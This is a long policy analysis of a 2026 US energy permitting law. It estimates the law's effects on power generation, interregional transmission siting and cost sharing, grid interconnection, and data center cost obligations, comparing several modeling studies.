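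The maintenance provision will have a quicker effect. Section 2233 makes it easier for owners to do routine repairs and replace equipment without waiting for FERC, according to *Congress passes permitting bill that would ease hydropower repairs* (2026). Significant departures from a plant's approved plans still generally need prior approval. Representative Nick Langworthy of New York, who wrote a related House bill, cited the roughly 2,600-megawatt Niagara Power Project as an example of what is at stake. Niagara's license runs until 2057, so it can benefit from easier repairs long before the new rules on license conditions affect it. Faster repairs would keep existing turbines running more of the time, but they wouldn't add new capacity on the scale of Niagara's.

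Section 2234 simplifies licensing for very small projects that draw energy from moving water. These projects could help remote villages that now burn diesel for electricity, but they are too small to affect the national supply.

A license doesn't guarantee that a company will build, either. International Water Power's *US hydropower policy reforms target licensing and development* (2026) counted 37 FERC-licensed projects that were unbuilt and at risk of losing their licenses. One, at Mason Dam in Oregon, would produce just 2.2 megawatts.

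### Wind and solar on federal land and offshore

Under a 2022 law, the Interior Department can issue rights-of-way for wind and solar farms on federal land only if it has recently offered land for oil and gas leasing. The department can easily meet this condition because a 2025 law requires regular oil and gas lease sales.

Section 2213 is meant to speed up renewable energy permits on federal land. Its effect depends heavily on whether Interior, which restricted wind and solar approvals in 2025, is willing to approve projects. In October 2025, BLM canceled its joint review of Esmeralda 7, a group of Nevada solar projects with a planned capacity of 6.2 gigawatts, and left the developers to apply separately. Projects of that size could make a noticeable difference to the western grid.

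From 2010 through 2023, wind and solar projects that completed a longer federal review added just under 1 gigawatt a year. If developers get new permits in 2027 and 2028 and build at that pace, they could add roughly 3 gigawatts from 2029 through 2031. Newer solar farms are often larger, so the total could be higher. But most projects that start now will miss the federal tax credits, which may make some of them too expensive to build.

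Offshore wind takes much longer. After getting a lease, a developer needs approval of a detailed construction plan and several other permits. Revolution Wind began producing power about 13 years after getting its lease. Sections 2251 and 2252 cover offshore energy and offshore transmission, but a wind farm on a lease sold in 2027 would be very unlikely to produce power by 2031. In January 2025, Trump withdrew federal waters from new wind leasing. The court ruling against his wind permitting freeze did not restore those lease sales.

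For offshore wind, the Act's protection of issued permits matters far more in the short run. The five wind farms that Interior halted in December 2025 have a combined planned capacity of about 5.8 gigawatts.

### Gas

States issue most of the permits for a gas plant on private land, so the Act mainly affects the plant's fuel supply. The Interior Department leases federal land and waters for drilling, but those leases produce only about a tenth of US gas, so faster drilling permits there would have little effect on most power plants.

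The categorical exclusion for upgrades to existing gas pipelines, which the R Street Institute supported, matters more. It could help companies enlarge pipelines along routes they already use, especially when combined with the limits on state water reviews and NEPA lawsuits. Pipeline companies can already build small additions without a separate FERC application, so larger expansions should benefit most.

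A pipeline expansion of 500 million cubic feet a day, for example, would carry enough gas to run about 3,300 megawatts of efficient power plants around the clock. If FERC approved the expansion in 2028, the gas could be flowing by 2030. A shortage of gas turbines might still delay the plants, and some of the gas might go to heating or export instead.

Section 2211 covers permits on nonfederal land. It appears to apply the idea behind section 2225 to oil and gas wells by dropping the federal permit where the government owns only a small part of the underground resource. Companies could drill some wells sooner, but power plants usually buy gas from a large network and don't depend on any one well.

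### Who will process the applications

Agencies need staff to meet these deadlines. A separate law, the License to Drill Act, extended a program that uses industry fees to pay for processing oil and gas permits. Its sponsor said in the House debate, published by govinfo, that a permit could wait for months because the government lacked the capacity to keep up. Section 2227 of the 2026 bill would let Interior charge geothermal developers for the cost of handling leases, permits and inspections. This is sensible because fee income grows when more companies apply, while Congress may not raise an agency's budget to match.

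Funding is less of a problem at FERC and the NRC, which already recover most of their costs from the companies they regulate, but they compete with those companies for engineers and lawyers. Section 1504, in the nuclear title, deals with pay for career officials, and section 2241 covers staffing at FERC. Both could help the agencies keep experienced staff, although a new engineer may need a year or more of training before handling a difficult application alone.

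Even a well-staffed BLM office may have to wait for an opinion from a Fish and Wildlife Service office that is short of biologists.

### How much power the changes could add by 2031

The table gives rough estimates based on construction times and past building rates. They cover only the provisions for each energy source, except that the gas estimate also includes the Act's easier pipeline reviews.

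| Source | Main change | Possible new power by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hearings and licensing of enrichment plants | Almost none |
| Geothermal | Categorical exclusions and faster drilling permits | Several hundred megawatts |
| Hydropower | Easier repairs and limits on license conditions | Very little, but existing dams may run more |
| Wind and solar on federal land | Faster permits | About 3 gigawatts, if Interior approves projects |
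| Offshore wind | Leasing and transmission | None from new leases |
| Gas | Easier pipeline expansions | Several gigawatts, if companies can get turbines |

The provisions that matter for power within five years are those on gas pipelines, geothermal drilling, hydropower repairs, and wind and solar permits on federal land. The nuclear title, the offshore leasing provisions and the new rules for hydropower licenses matter little on that timescale but could be important in the 2030s.

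US developers added roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Even if every estimate in the table is right, these provisions would add only a small fraction of what the country is likely to build by 2031.

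## Long-distance transmission lines: the new rules and their projected effects

The Act's transmission rules could eventually add much more power than its rules for particular kinds of plant, but they will take longer to do so. They change how long-distance lines are planned, permitted and paid for. In *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026), Gretchen Kershaw of the consultancy Grid Strategies said earlier reforms never dealt with all three together.

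The four slowest years for US high-voltage line construction since at least 2010 were 2021 through 2024, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a Rhodium Group study (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026). A high-voltage interstate line takes an average of ten years to build, they write, "if it gets built at all."

### Why so few lines connect regions

An interregional line needs several approvals, and a single refusal can stop it. State regulators usually ask whether a line serves their own state's customers. In 2011, Kansas approved the Grain Belt Express, a line to carry wind power east through Missouri and Illinois. Missouri rejected it in 2015, partly because regulators weren't convinced that the state needed it. The state rejected the line again in 2017 and approved it in 2019.

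The regional planners are a second obstacle. Under FERC's Order No. 1000, two regions share the cost of a line between them only if each selects it in its own plan, using its own methods. One region might count 20 years of cheaper power and fewer blackouts and find that a line is worth $1.60 for every dollar it costs. If its neighbor counts only 10 years of cheaper power, it might value the line at 80 cents per dollar of cost and leave it out of its plan. No rule would then determine who pays for the neighbor's half.

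Some utilities also lose money when a new line lets in cheaper power. Pomerantz and Tait (2026), in *Monopoly utilities are likely to try to kill transmission reform*, cite an estimate by the economist Catherine Hausman that better connections would have cut the net revenues of two subsidiaries of the southern utility company Entergy by $850 million in 2022. Customers would have gained from the cheaper power, but Entergy has a large say in planning the grid.

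The Energy Department's *Transmission Impact Assessment* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It said the country had failed for a decade to build transmission as fast as it needed to, and named planning, permitting and cost allocation as the key challenges.

### Which lines FERC can now approve

Section 2101 lets FERC approve large interstate lines anywhere it has authority, not only in the national interest corridors that the Energy Department never made final. FERC must find that a line is in the public interest, and the bill abolishes the corridors, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting*. DiGangi describes the September bill, but Orrick confirms that the enacted law extends FERC's authority beyond the corridors.

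Removing the corridors eliminates the step that had blocked the older power for two decades. A developer can now propose a line without the Energy Department first choosing the area.

| | Backstop authority before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Only in a corridor that the Energy Department has designated | Large interstate lines that meet criteria in the law |
| When FERC can step in | A state has rejected the line, taken more than a year, or attached unworkable conditions | A state hasn't approved the line within a year |
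| Whether FERC has to consider the line | No | Yes, under the September text |
| What FERC has to find | The line is in the public interest and reduces congestion, among other tests | The line is in the public interest |

Accounts differ on whether FERC can approve a line that a state has rejected. Pomerantz and Tait wrote in October that it could, and that it could also approve a line when a state was taking too long to decide. St. John, writing after Congress passed the bill, mentions only states that have gone a year without approving or denying a project. The difference would be important because the Fourth Circuit held in 2009 that FERC's backstop authority did not cover rejections. But Congress restored FERC's power to override rejections in 2021, and a law meant to strengthen the backstop is unlikely to have removed it.

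States still decide first, and a state that approves a line within the year can choose the route and set conditions. The threat of losing that control to FERC may speed up some state decisions, even where FERC never issues a permit. A state that strongly opposes a line can use its year to build a record against it, but can no longer be sure that its decision will be final.

A line that FERC approves still needs a right-of-way to cross federal land, and FERC has to complete a NEPA review before it decides. Environmental impact statements begun since 2010 took a median of 34 months for transmission lines and 15 months for pipelines, according to the Rhodium study of 53 lines and 35 pipelines. Supporters of the Act hope that having one federal decision-maker will bring the median for transmission lines closer to that for pipelines. Part of the gap probably has other causes, since King and colleagues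 also found that longer lines tend to have longer reviews.

A FERC permit also gives the developer the power to take private land. Under the older backstop law, a developer that couldn't reach a deal with an owner could go to federal or state court to take the land, paying its market value plus any loss in value to the rest of the property. The Act extends this power to many more lines, which is why it worried the Farm Bureau.

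The older law did not let developers take land that belonged to a state. If that limit still applies, a state that opposes a line could refuse to let it cross a state forest or wildlife area, and the developer would have to route the line around it. Pipeline companies with a FERC certificate, however, can take state-owned property under the Supreme Court's ruling in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021).

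### Joint planning between regions

Section 2103 requires neighboring regions to agree on common planning methods and plan lines together, whereas Order No. 1000 only required them to coordinate.

The closest earlier reform was FERC's Order No. 1920, issued in May 2024. It requires each region to plan at least 20 years ahead, test its plans against at least three scenarios, and count seven kinds of benefit, including fewer power failures and lower costs during extreme weather. Regions must repeat this planning at least every five years. But the order deals mainly with lines inside a region. It updated neighboring regions' duty to coordinate but did not require them to produce a joint plan.

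The Act also writes Order 1920's requirements into law, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026). A future FERC could have repealed or weakened the order by a majority vote after a new rulemaking, but it can't do that to a statute. Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, considers this legal backing for FERC the most important part of this title of the Act, because it lets the commission take bolder steps with less risk of losing in court.

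Under the September bill, the Energy Department would also study congestion and could choose regions for public financing, Lala reports. Public money could help fund a line that would benefit the country but that no group of customers is ready to pay for yet. The department wouldn't have to choose any regions, so the financing would depend on the administration.

Joint planning doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the lines in the plan. Two regions can use the same method and still disagree about future demand or gas prices. The common method makes it easier to see what they disagree about, and FERC can settle the dispute if they can't.

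### Who pays for a line

The Act sets federal standards for dividing a transmission line's cost among the regions that benefit. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, calls cost sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in DiGangi (2026), *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*.

A hypothetical line shows why. It costs $2 billion and brings three regions $3 billion in measured benefits over its life. Region A gets 60 percent of the benefits ($1.8 billion), Region B 30 percent ($900 million) and Region C 10 percent ($300 million). If each region pays in proportion to its benefits, they pay $1.2 billion, $600 million and $200 million. The table shows what happens if one region refuses to pay and the other two cover its share in proportion to their own benefits.

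| | All three pay | C refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A pays | $1.2 billion | $1.33 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Region B pays | $600 million | $667 million | Nothing |
| Region C pays | $200 million | Nothing | $286 million |
| Benefits for each dollar the payers spend | $1.50 | $1.35 | $1.05 |

If C refuses to pay, the line is still worth building for A and B, although C gets $300 million in benefits for free. If B refuses, the benefits to A and C barely exceed the cost. Order No. 1000 lets planners require as much as $1.25 in benefits for each dollar of cost, so the line could fail that test even though its benefits for all three exceed its cost by $1 billion. If A refuses, B and C would have to pay $2 billion for $1.2 billion in benefits, so the line would not be built.

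These figures hold only if the other regions are willing to pay more, and they may not be. Once C has avoided its $200 million, B has a reason to claim that it doesn't need the line either, because each region does best if the line gets built and somebody else pays.

Under a binding federal standard, C could no longer refuse to pay just because it didn't want to, but it could still argue that planners overestimated its benefits. If it persuaded FERC that the true figure was $150 million, its share would fall to about $105 million, and A and B would pay the rest. Such a dispute can take a long time, but it concerns a few percent of the cost and probably wouldn't stop the line from being built.

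The result still depends heavily on which benefits planners count, which has long been disputed. If most of what C gains is protection against blackouts and planners leave that out, C pays almost nothing. The Act can require everyone to use similar methods, but their estimates would still rely on uncertain forecasts of events such as a winter storm in 2045.

### Local lines, competition and combined studies

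Utilities have kept building local lines even as construction of long ones slowed. Pomerantz and Tait, critics of the industry, explain that a utility earns a profit on what it builds and that a short line inside its own territory doesn't threaten its power plants. Local lines also get less scrutiny than regional ones. Some local lines are necessary, since poles and wires wear out. But a utility may replace three old local lines one by one when a single larger line would have been cheaper.

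Section 2104 lets state regulators refer a utility's local planning to a joint team from FERC and the states. In the September version, the team would investigate whether the utility had passed over more efficient or cheaper local projects, or had interfered with regional planning. FERC could then reduce the utility's profit rate on the lines and fine it up to $5 million per project, with the money going to the state.

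The cut in profits could be the larger penalty. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a local line, half of it shareholders' money, and FERC allows shareholders a 10 percent return. They earn about $10 million in the first year, so the maximum fine costs them six months' profit. Reducing the return to 9 percent costs them only $1 million in the first year, but roughly $20 million over 40 years. However, a state has to initiate the investigation, and some state regulators have approved of their utilities' local spending for years.

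Order 1920 is less strict. It requires utilities to hold public meetings about their local plans and to consider whether a larger line could replace an aging one, but it didn't create new penalties for poor choices.

Section 2105 bans the right of first refusal. In 2011, FERC removed most such rights from its own rules for regional lines whose costs many customers share. It proposed restoring some of them in 2022 but dropped the proposal, and utilities have kept seeking relief from competition. In *Competitive transmission delivers benefits for the AI economy and customers*, Rossi (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt, reports that a group of utilities asked FERC in 2026 to suspend competitive bidding for some projects, and he argues that the responses thoroughly refuted their case. A statutory ban will give FERC much less room to grant such requests.

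The ban may be narrower than its title suggests. Pomerantz and Tait describe it as a ban on *federal* rights of first refusal, as does DiGangi. About a dozen states have laws that give their own utilities the first chance to build, and those laws might survive unless courts find that they conflict with the Act or the Constitution. A long line could then be open to bidders in one state and reserved for the local utility in the next.

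Competition can lower prices, but utilities have long argued that bidding slows construction. A few extra months of bidding are probably worth it for a line that takes ten years anyway, if the winner agrees to limit its costs, but they may not be for a short line that has to be ready for next summer.

Section 2106 combines two studies that grid operators have usually done separately, one to plan lines for the whole region and one to work out which upgrades each new power plant needs. When these studies are separate, fifty solar farms that connect one at a time may each pay for a small upgrade, even though one big line would have served them all for less. Orrick reports that every regional grid operator now has to create a combined process and run it at least every two years. The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid across much of the Great Plains, had already designed one.

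The requirement applies only to regional operators, so it doesn't cover most of the Southeast, where utilities run the grid themselves. Pomerantz and Tait say those utilities have done the most to block new transmission.

The substitute amendment kept all five sections under the same headings. The U.S. Senate text also added a section on how regional grid operators govern themselves, which could affect how much influence utilities have over the plans.

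### What the Rhodium Group projected

King and colleagues published the Rhodium study on November 2, so it covers the September version of the bill. They compared the US energy system with and without the bill using the National Energy Modeling System, which the federal government built for its own energy forecasts. The model covers the whole economy, so it can track gas going to factories and export terminals as well as power plants.

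The study includes the transmission and pipeline provisions, easier connections for new plants, and the rule that protects other customers from data center costs. NRDC's summary of the study doesn't list permit protection, which supports Bookbinder's complaint that the modeling left it out.

King and colleagues tested the bill under two main sets of assumptions. One has expensive gas, cheap renewables and ordinary economic growth, and includes only the gas export terminals already under construction. The other has cheap gas, expensive renewables and faster growth, and adds terminals that have permits but haven't been started. Their results are ranges:

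- Developers would build interregional transmission at nearly three times the average rate of the past decade or more.
- The country would add between 17 and 249 gigawatts more clean power through 2040.
- Households would save $50 to $78 a year on electricity in 2040.
- Greenhouse gas emissions would be 5 million to 148 million metric tons lower in 2040, and up to 1.5 billion tons lower in total by then.
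- Exports of liquefied natural gas would be 8 to 15 percent higher, on top of a large increase that is already coming.

Projections for clean power range from an average of about 1 gigawatt to 18 gigawatts a year from 2027 through 2040. Gas prices and the cost of solar panels, which the Act barely affects, seem to matter more than the Act does. New lines let developers build a lot of renewables if renewables are cheap, but the same lines carry more power from gas plants if gas is cheap.

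The largest cut in emissions, 148 million tons, is about 4 percent of emissions from the whole US economy, and the smallest rounds to zero. Emissions fell in every scenario, even though the bill also helps pipelines. But these figures cover only US emissions, and other countries will burn the extra gas that the United States exports. That could raise or lower world emissions, depending on whether the gas replaces wind or coal, which can't be determined from a model of the US economy.

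The projected savings on bills are roughly $4 to $6.50 a month. Part of that comes from making data centers pay for the costs they cause, so the new lines alone would save less.

### Three other models

Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* is more optimistic. Its model covers only the power sector but divides the country into 90 regions and represents transmission in much more detail. In its central case, total transmission capacity in 2041 is 30 percent higher than without the bill, and capacity between regions more than doubles. The power system costs 3.5 to 7 percent less to run each year, saving more than $350 billion through 2050.

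The climate group C2ES also found lower costs and emissions in its *New Nationwide Analysis*. NRDC, which opposed the bill, ran a fourth model and compared all four in its paper. Each group's figures are in million metric tons of greenhouse gases.

| Study | What it covers | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Whole economy | 5 to 148 lower in 2040 |
| Resources for the Future | Power sector | 50 to 175 lower in 2040, about 110 in the central case |
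| C2ES | Power sector | 173 lower in 2035 |
| NRDC, low-emissions case | Power sector | 54 lower in 2038, 33 lower in 2050 |
| NRDC, high-emissions case | Power sector | 30 higher in 2038, 165 higher in 2050 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they use different years and include different parts of the bill. All except NRDC's high-emissions case show effects in the same direction.

### How critics read the same numbers

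NRDC calls the climate benefits of the transmission provisions "real but modest," as St. John reports, and thinks the other studies overstate them. One of its objections is that those studies credit the Act with regional planning that Order 1920 already required.

NRDC estimated the effects of the Act and Order 1920 separately. In its low-emissions case, the Act cuts emissions by 54 million tons in 2038 and the order cuts them by another 39 million. By 2050, the Act accounts for 33 million tons and the order for 74 million, so the Act's share of the total reduction falls from more than half to less than a third.

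This happens largely because NRDC assumed that interregional lines could open in 2032 with the Act and in 2038 under Order 1920 alone. The Act's main benefit is then a six-year head start, which matters less over time. But this assumption favors Order 1920, which never required regions to plan lines together. If the order alone would have produced few interregional lines even after 2038, more of the benefit is due to the Act. The Act also deserves some credit for making the order hard to repeal.

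NRDC's other main objection is that most models hold gas prices and electricity demand constant. A law that makes pipelines easier to build could make gas cheaper, and cheap gas competes with wind and solar. The high-emissions case therefore assumes lower gas prices, more data centers and an administration that keeps blocking wind and solar through 2028, and emissions rise under those assumptions.

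That case is weak evidence that the Act would cause the increase, because NRDC never ran the same assumptions without the Act and says the lower gas prices and higher demand may not be fully due to it. If gas becomes cheap and data centers multiply, emissions will probably rise under any permitting law, and new transmission might make the increase smaller. The case is still a reasonable warning about what could happen over the next 25 years.

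Supporters have a better answer on pipelines. C2ES ran its model again with more gas pipelines and lower gas prices, and NRDC's table shows the same cut of 173 million tons. The Rhodium study also included pipelines. Gas prices could still fall more than the models assumed.

NRDC has the stronger case on the administration's behavior. The other models either leave out the administration's restrictions on wind and solar or treat them as ending when the bill passes. They also leave out tariffs, which make turbines and power lines more expensive. A new line from a windy area does little to cut emissions if nobody can get a permit for the wind farm. Permit protection might help with that, but it might also keep old gas and coal plants running, and none of these models shows which effect is larger.

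All of the studies also leave out harm other than emissions, such as damage to wetlands or sacred sites.

### Objections from states and utilities

Christie (2026), in *The Senate permitting bill holds promise but needs amendments*, called parts of the September bill overreaching and asked for targeted changes. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman who spent years as a state regulator in Virginia, dissented from Order 1920 in 2024, arguing that it would make customers in some states pay for lines that serve other states' energy policies.

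Suppose one state requires its utilities to buy 80 percent clean power, and a neighbor has no such rule. A new line lets the first state import wind power and lowers prices a little in the second. Planners can count the lower prices as a benefit and charge the second state for it. Its regulators might reasonably object that nobody would have proposed the line without the first state's policy. Supporters answer that customers pay only for benefits they get, whatever the reason for the line. This is fair if the estimates of those benefits are right, but state officials will have to defend the charges to their voters either way.

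Utilities' objections are partly about money, as the Entergy figures suggest. But a utility that must provide reliable power also has reason to worry about depending on a distant plant and a line that another company built, because customers will blame the local utility if the line fails during a heat wave.

The national associations for electric cooperatives (NRECA) and publicly owned utilities (APPA) strongly supported the bill, on the condition that it include a change protecting their members from new FERC regulation. They said local boards already hold these utilities accountable. Together their members serve nearly 100 million people, so the exemption could complicate cost allocation. If a line benefits a large cooperative that FERC has little power over, other customers may have to cover the cooperative's share of the cost unless it volunteers to pay.

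### FERC's new workload

In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) says the commission's main question is what to do first. FERC has five commissioners and has never issued a permit for a power line. It now has to set up a permitting process, write rules on joint planning and cost allocation, help investigate local lines, and settle the disputes that follow. The September bill also called for rules on advanced transmission technology and the costs of large loads.

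FERC has approved gas pipelines for decades, so it already has staff who know how to review a route and deal with landowners. It can also adapt the detailed procedures it wrote in 2024 for its backstop authority. The Act's separate sections on FERC's fees and staffing should help, though new employees won't be much use in the first year.

Planning rules will take longer. FERC took about 13 months to go from proposal to final rule on Order No. 1000, and almost three years from the first notice to the final rule on Order No. 1920. After a final rule, each region has to file a compliance plan, which FERC has to approve or correct. Regions often ask for extra time, and opponents sue.

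FERC has good reason to begin with joint planning, because every later step depends on it. But it will have to divide its attention between planning and large loads, since data centers are connecting to the grid now and the benefits of joint planning are years away.

### When the first lines could carry power

The table gives an optimistic schedule for three lines, in which FERC reviews each line in two years, the companies take a little more than three years to buy land and build, and no lawsuit stops them. SunZia, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about three years to build after its last major federal approval in 2023.

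| Step | A line that a state has already delayed for a year | A new line | A line from a joint regional plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's planning rule | Not needed | Not needed | Early 2028 |
| First joint plan | Not needed | Not needed | Late 2030 |
| State's year to decide ends | Already over | Early 2028 | Late 2031 |
| Line has its permits | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 | Late 2033 |
| Line carries power | Late 2032 | Mid-2033 | Early 2037 |

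The first column assumes that FERC can accept applications by the middle of 2027. Few lines fit this column, which requires a finished design, a developer who can pay and a state that won't decide. The new line in the second column would also need customers who have already agreed to pay for it, because it can't wait for the new cost-allocation rules. Most of the lines in the projections belong in the third column because they depend on joint planning and shared costs. The schedule in that column is close to the ten-year average.

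Germany's experience suggests that approvals can speed up quickly. After the country streamlined its process, the federal regulator approved 45 percent more kilometers of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024, King and colleagues report. But crews still have to build those lines, and American developers need transformers and other equipment that can take years to arrive.

NRDC's assumption that interregional lines can open in 2032 therefore looks about five years too early for most of them. Later openings reduce the Act's benefits in the 2030s, but not necessarily in the long run, because delays could hold up lines under Order 1920 as well. Resources for the Future projects near-term cuts of roughly 200 million tons of carbon dioxide from the power sector. Most of that would have to come from the faster parts of the Act, such as connecting plants sooner and putting better wires on existing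 lines, rather than from new long-distance lines.

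## Connecting power plants and data centers to the grid, and who pays

Most of the interregional lines the Act encourages won't open until the mid-2030s, so plants built before then will have to connect to the existing grid. Four sections of the Act are meant to speed up those connections or let existing lines carry more power. A fifth, section 2107, makes data centers pay more for the grid they use.

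### From application to operation

To connect a 200-megawatt solar farm under FERC's standard rules, a company applies during a set window, proves it has the right to use nearly all the land it needs, and pays a $250,000 study deposit plus a larger deposit to show it's serious. The grid operator or utility then studies all the projects from that window as a group. The first study identifies the lines and transformers the group would overload and divides the cost of upgrades among the projects. If developers drop out, the operator or utility may have to repeat this study. A second study estimates equipment costs in more detail. The company then signs an interconnection agreement, which commits it to pay its share. The utility builds the upgrades while the company builds the solar farm.

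FERC's Order No. 2023 required utilities to study projects in groups. Before that, many utilities studied projects one at a time by application date, so a speculative project near the front of the queue could delay all those behind it. The order also gave utilities 150 days to finish a group's first study and set fines for missing the deadline.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of plants and batteries waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024, far more than the capacity of all the power plants then running. The median project finished between 2018 and 2024 took more than four years from application to operation, compared with less than two years for those finished between 2000 and 2007. By the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 77% of the capacity they had applied to connect from 2000 through 2019, and only 13% of it was operating.

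High upgrade costs seem to drive out many projects. In PJM, the laboratory found that connection costs averaged $240 per kilowatt for projects still in the queue in 2020–2022 and $599 for those that withdrew. At those rates, connecting the 200-megawatt solar farm would cost $48 million or about $120 million.

### Faster connection studies

Section 2110 is meant to shorten the study stage. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, the September bill required automated systems for connecting new projects. The substitute kept the section under the same heading.

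Automation can greatly speed up the calculations. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, tested software that took 10 days to reproduce a group study that had originally taken 686 days. But the comparison overstates the time the software saves, because much of the original time probably went to correcting data and waiting for developers to make decisions.

The country adds about 50 gigawatts of capacity a year, so if every project connected a year sooner, up to 50 gigawatts more could be running at the end of 2031. The real gain will be much smaller, because faster studies don't help projects held up by problems with financing, equipment or local permits. In 2025 PJM said that about 46 gigawatts of projects that had cleared its studies were still unbuilt because of such problems.

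### More power on existing lines

Utilities usually limit the power on a line to what it can safely carry on a hot, still day, because hot wires sag. The line could safely carry more on a cool or windy day, and sensors that measure actual conditions let the operator use that extra capacity. Other devices shift power from heavily loaded lines to ones with spare capacity. Section 2109 covers these grid-enhancing technologies.

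PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, put sensors on several congested lines in 2022 for less than $1 million, while rebuilding them would have cost about $50 million. On one line, the yearly cost of congestion fell from about $66 million to less than $2 million, although weather and fuel prices also affect that figure. The research group RMI estimated in 2024 that grid-enhancing technologies could make room for 6.6 gigawatts of new plants in five PJM states by 2027.

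Utilities have had little reason to buy the sensors, because a $50 million rebuild earns their shareholders about 50 times as much profit. A federal requirement could therefore matter more than better technology. FERC has to write the rules first, which could take a year or more.

Section 2102 makes it easier to do work in an existing right-of-way, including reconductoring, which means replacing a line's wires with ones that carry more power. American Electric Power reconductored about 240 miles of high-voltage circuits in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas between 2012 and 2015, roughly doubling their capacity while keeping the lines running. A 2024 study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the research group GridLab found that reconductoring usually costs less than half as much as building a new line of similar capacity.

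But lighter environmental review will speed up only some of these projects. Putting new wires on a line that crosses private land often requires no federal review, and the Energy Department widened its categorical exclusion for such work in 2024. The Act should help most on federal land in the West. On long lines, voltage problems can limit power flow before heat does, so better wires alone may add little capacity.

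### Home batteries and other small plants

The item in the Senate committee's fact sheet that matches section 2108, "dispatchable energy systems market access," would require wholesale electricity markets to admit distributed generation and virtual power plants. Virtual power plants are groups of home batteries, thermostats and similar devices that a company controls together. The section's heading suggests gas plants, which operators can turn on when needed, but the fact sheet item is about much smaller equipment, and large gas plants can already sell into those markets.

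In a July 2025 test, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 megawatts for two hours, about as much as a medium-sized gas plant. They were already installed, so nobody had to wait for a connection study. FERC ordered grid operators in 2020 to let such groups of batteries into their markets, but several operators won long extensions, and PJM's runs until 2028. The Act makes that requirement harder to repeal, but batteries will join the markets sooner only if FERC uses the Act to enforce earlier deadlines.

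The table gives rough estimates of the gains from all four sections. These gains overlap because one solar farm may need both a faster grid connection study and a better transmission line.

| Section | Main change | Possible gain by the end of 2031 | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2110 | Automated connection studies | 10 to 20 gigawatts of plants running earlier | 2028 or 2029 |
| 2109 | Sensors and flow controls on existing lines | Room for 5 to 20 gigawatts | 2028 |
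| 2102 | New wires in existing rights-of-way | Room for several gigawatts, mostly in the West | 2028 to 2030 |
| 2108 | Market access for small plants and batteries | A few gigawatts at times of high demand | 2028 |

### Which data centers have to pay

Before the Act, large electricity users paid for their power but, unlike power plants, did not necessarily pay for the grid upgrades they needed, according to Latitude Media. By May 2026, the largest technology companies had signed a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to cover the full cost of their power and the infrastructure needed to supply it, according to Grid Strategies' *Federal Transmission Pricing Vol. 1* (2026).

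The House passed a weaker measure in September. It would have made states consider a standard under which data centers pay for the new plants and lines they need, as E&E News' *House committee approves data center energy bill* explained, but states could have rejected the standard. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. Martin Heinrich blocked it in the Senate because it didn't go far enough, CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reported. Two weeks later, he and the other sponsors released their own bill, which included a binding rule.

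Section 2107 applies to "computational loads," or data centers, that use the interstate grid, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). It doesn't cover an aluminum smelter that uses as much power. It presumably also doesn't cover data centers in most of Texas, which has its own grid outside FERC's control over rates, or data centers that get all their power from on-site generation.

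The version of the bill the Senate passed requires FERC to make large data centers pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Utilities must also report their sales to data centers separately, which will make it easier for regulators to check who is paying.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission under the September bill, compared with about $20 billion under existing policy. Edwards reports that the estimate covers ten years. Utilities would use the extra $35 billion to lower other customers' transmission charges.

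A new bill, S. 5848, could shrink that amount. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote on December 3, the day Trump signed the Act. According to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. Johnson, who opposes the bill, quotes Earthjustice's warning that the wording might cover cloud services and even the data centers that run chatbots, though Earthjustice called the effect uncertain. If courts read the exemption that broadly, the rule would not apply to many of the customers Congress wrote it for. S. 5848 also contains landowner protections from the package that senators blocked on November 19, which are not in the Act. The House was expected to vote on December 8, with a two-thirds majority needed.

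### What FERC and the states were already doing

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to take charge of connecting large loads to the transmission system, a job that had mostly belonged to utilities and states. FERC stopped short of that and in June 2026 ordered regional grid operators to fix their own rules. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) described the decision as putting the operators on a "short leash." FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

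Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM didn't address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, had already asked FERC in a complaint to charge large loads for the PJM upgrades they cause. Section 2107 now settles much of this question by statute.

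In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Under the Act, FERC can set what data centers pay for transmission, but states still set retail rates and oversee local wires. Goggin and colleagues say each state can also choose to adopt the Act's "Ratepayer Protection Floor," a set of further protections.

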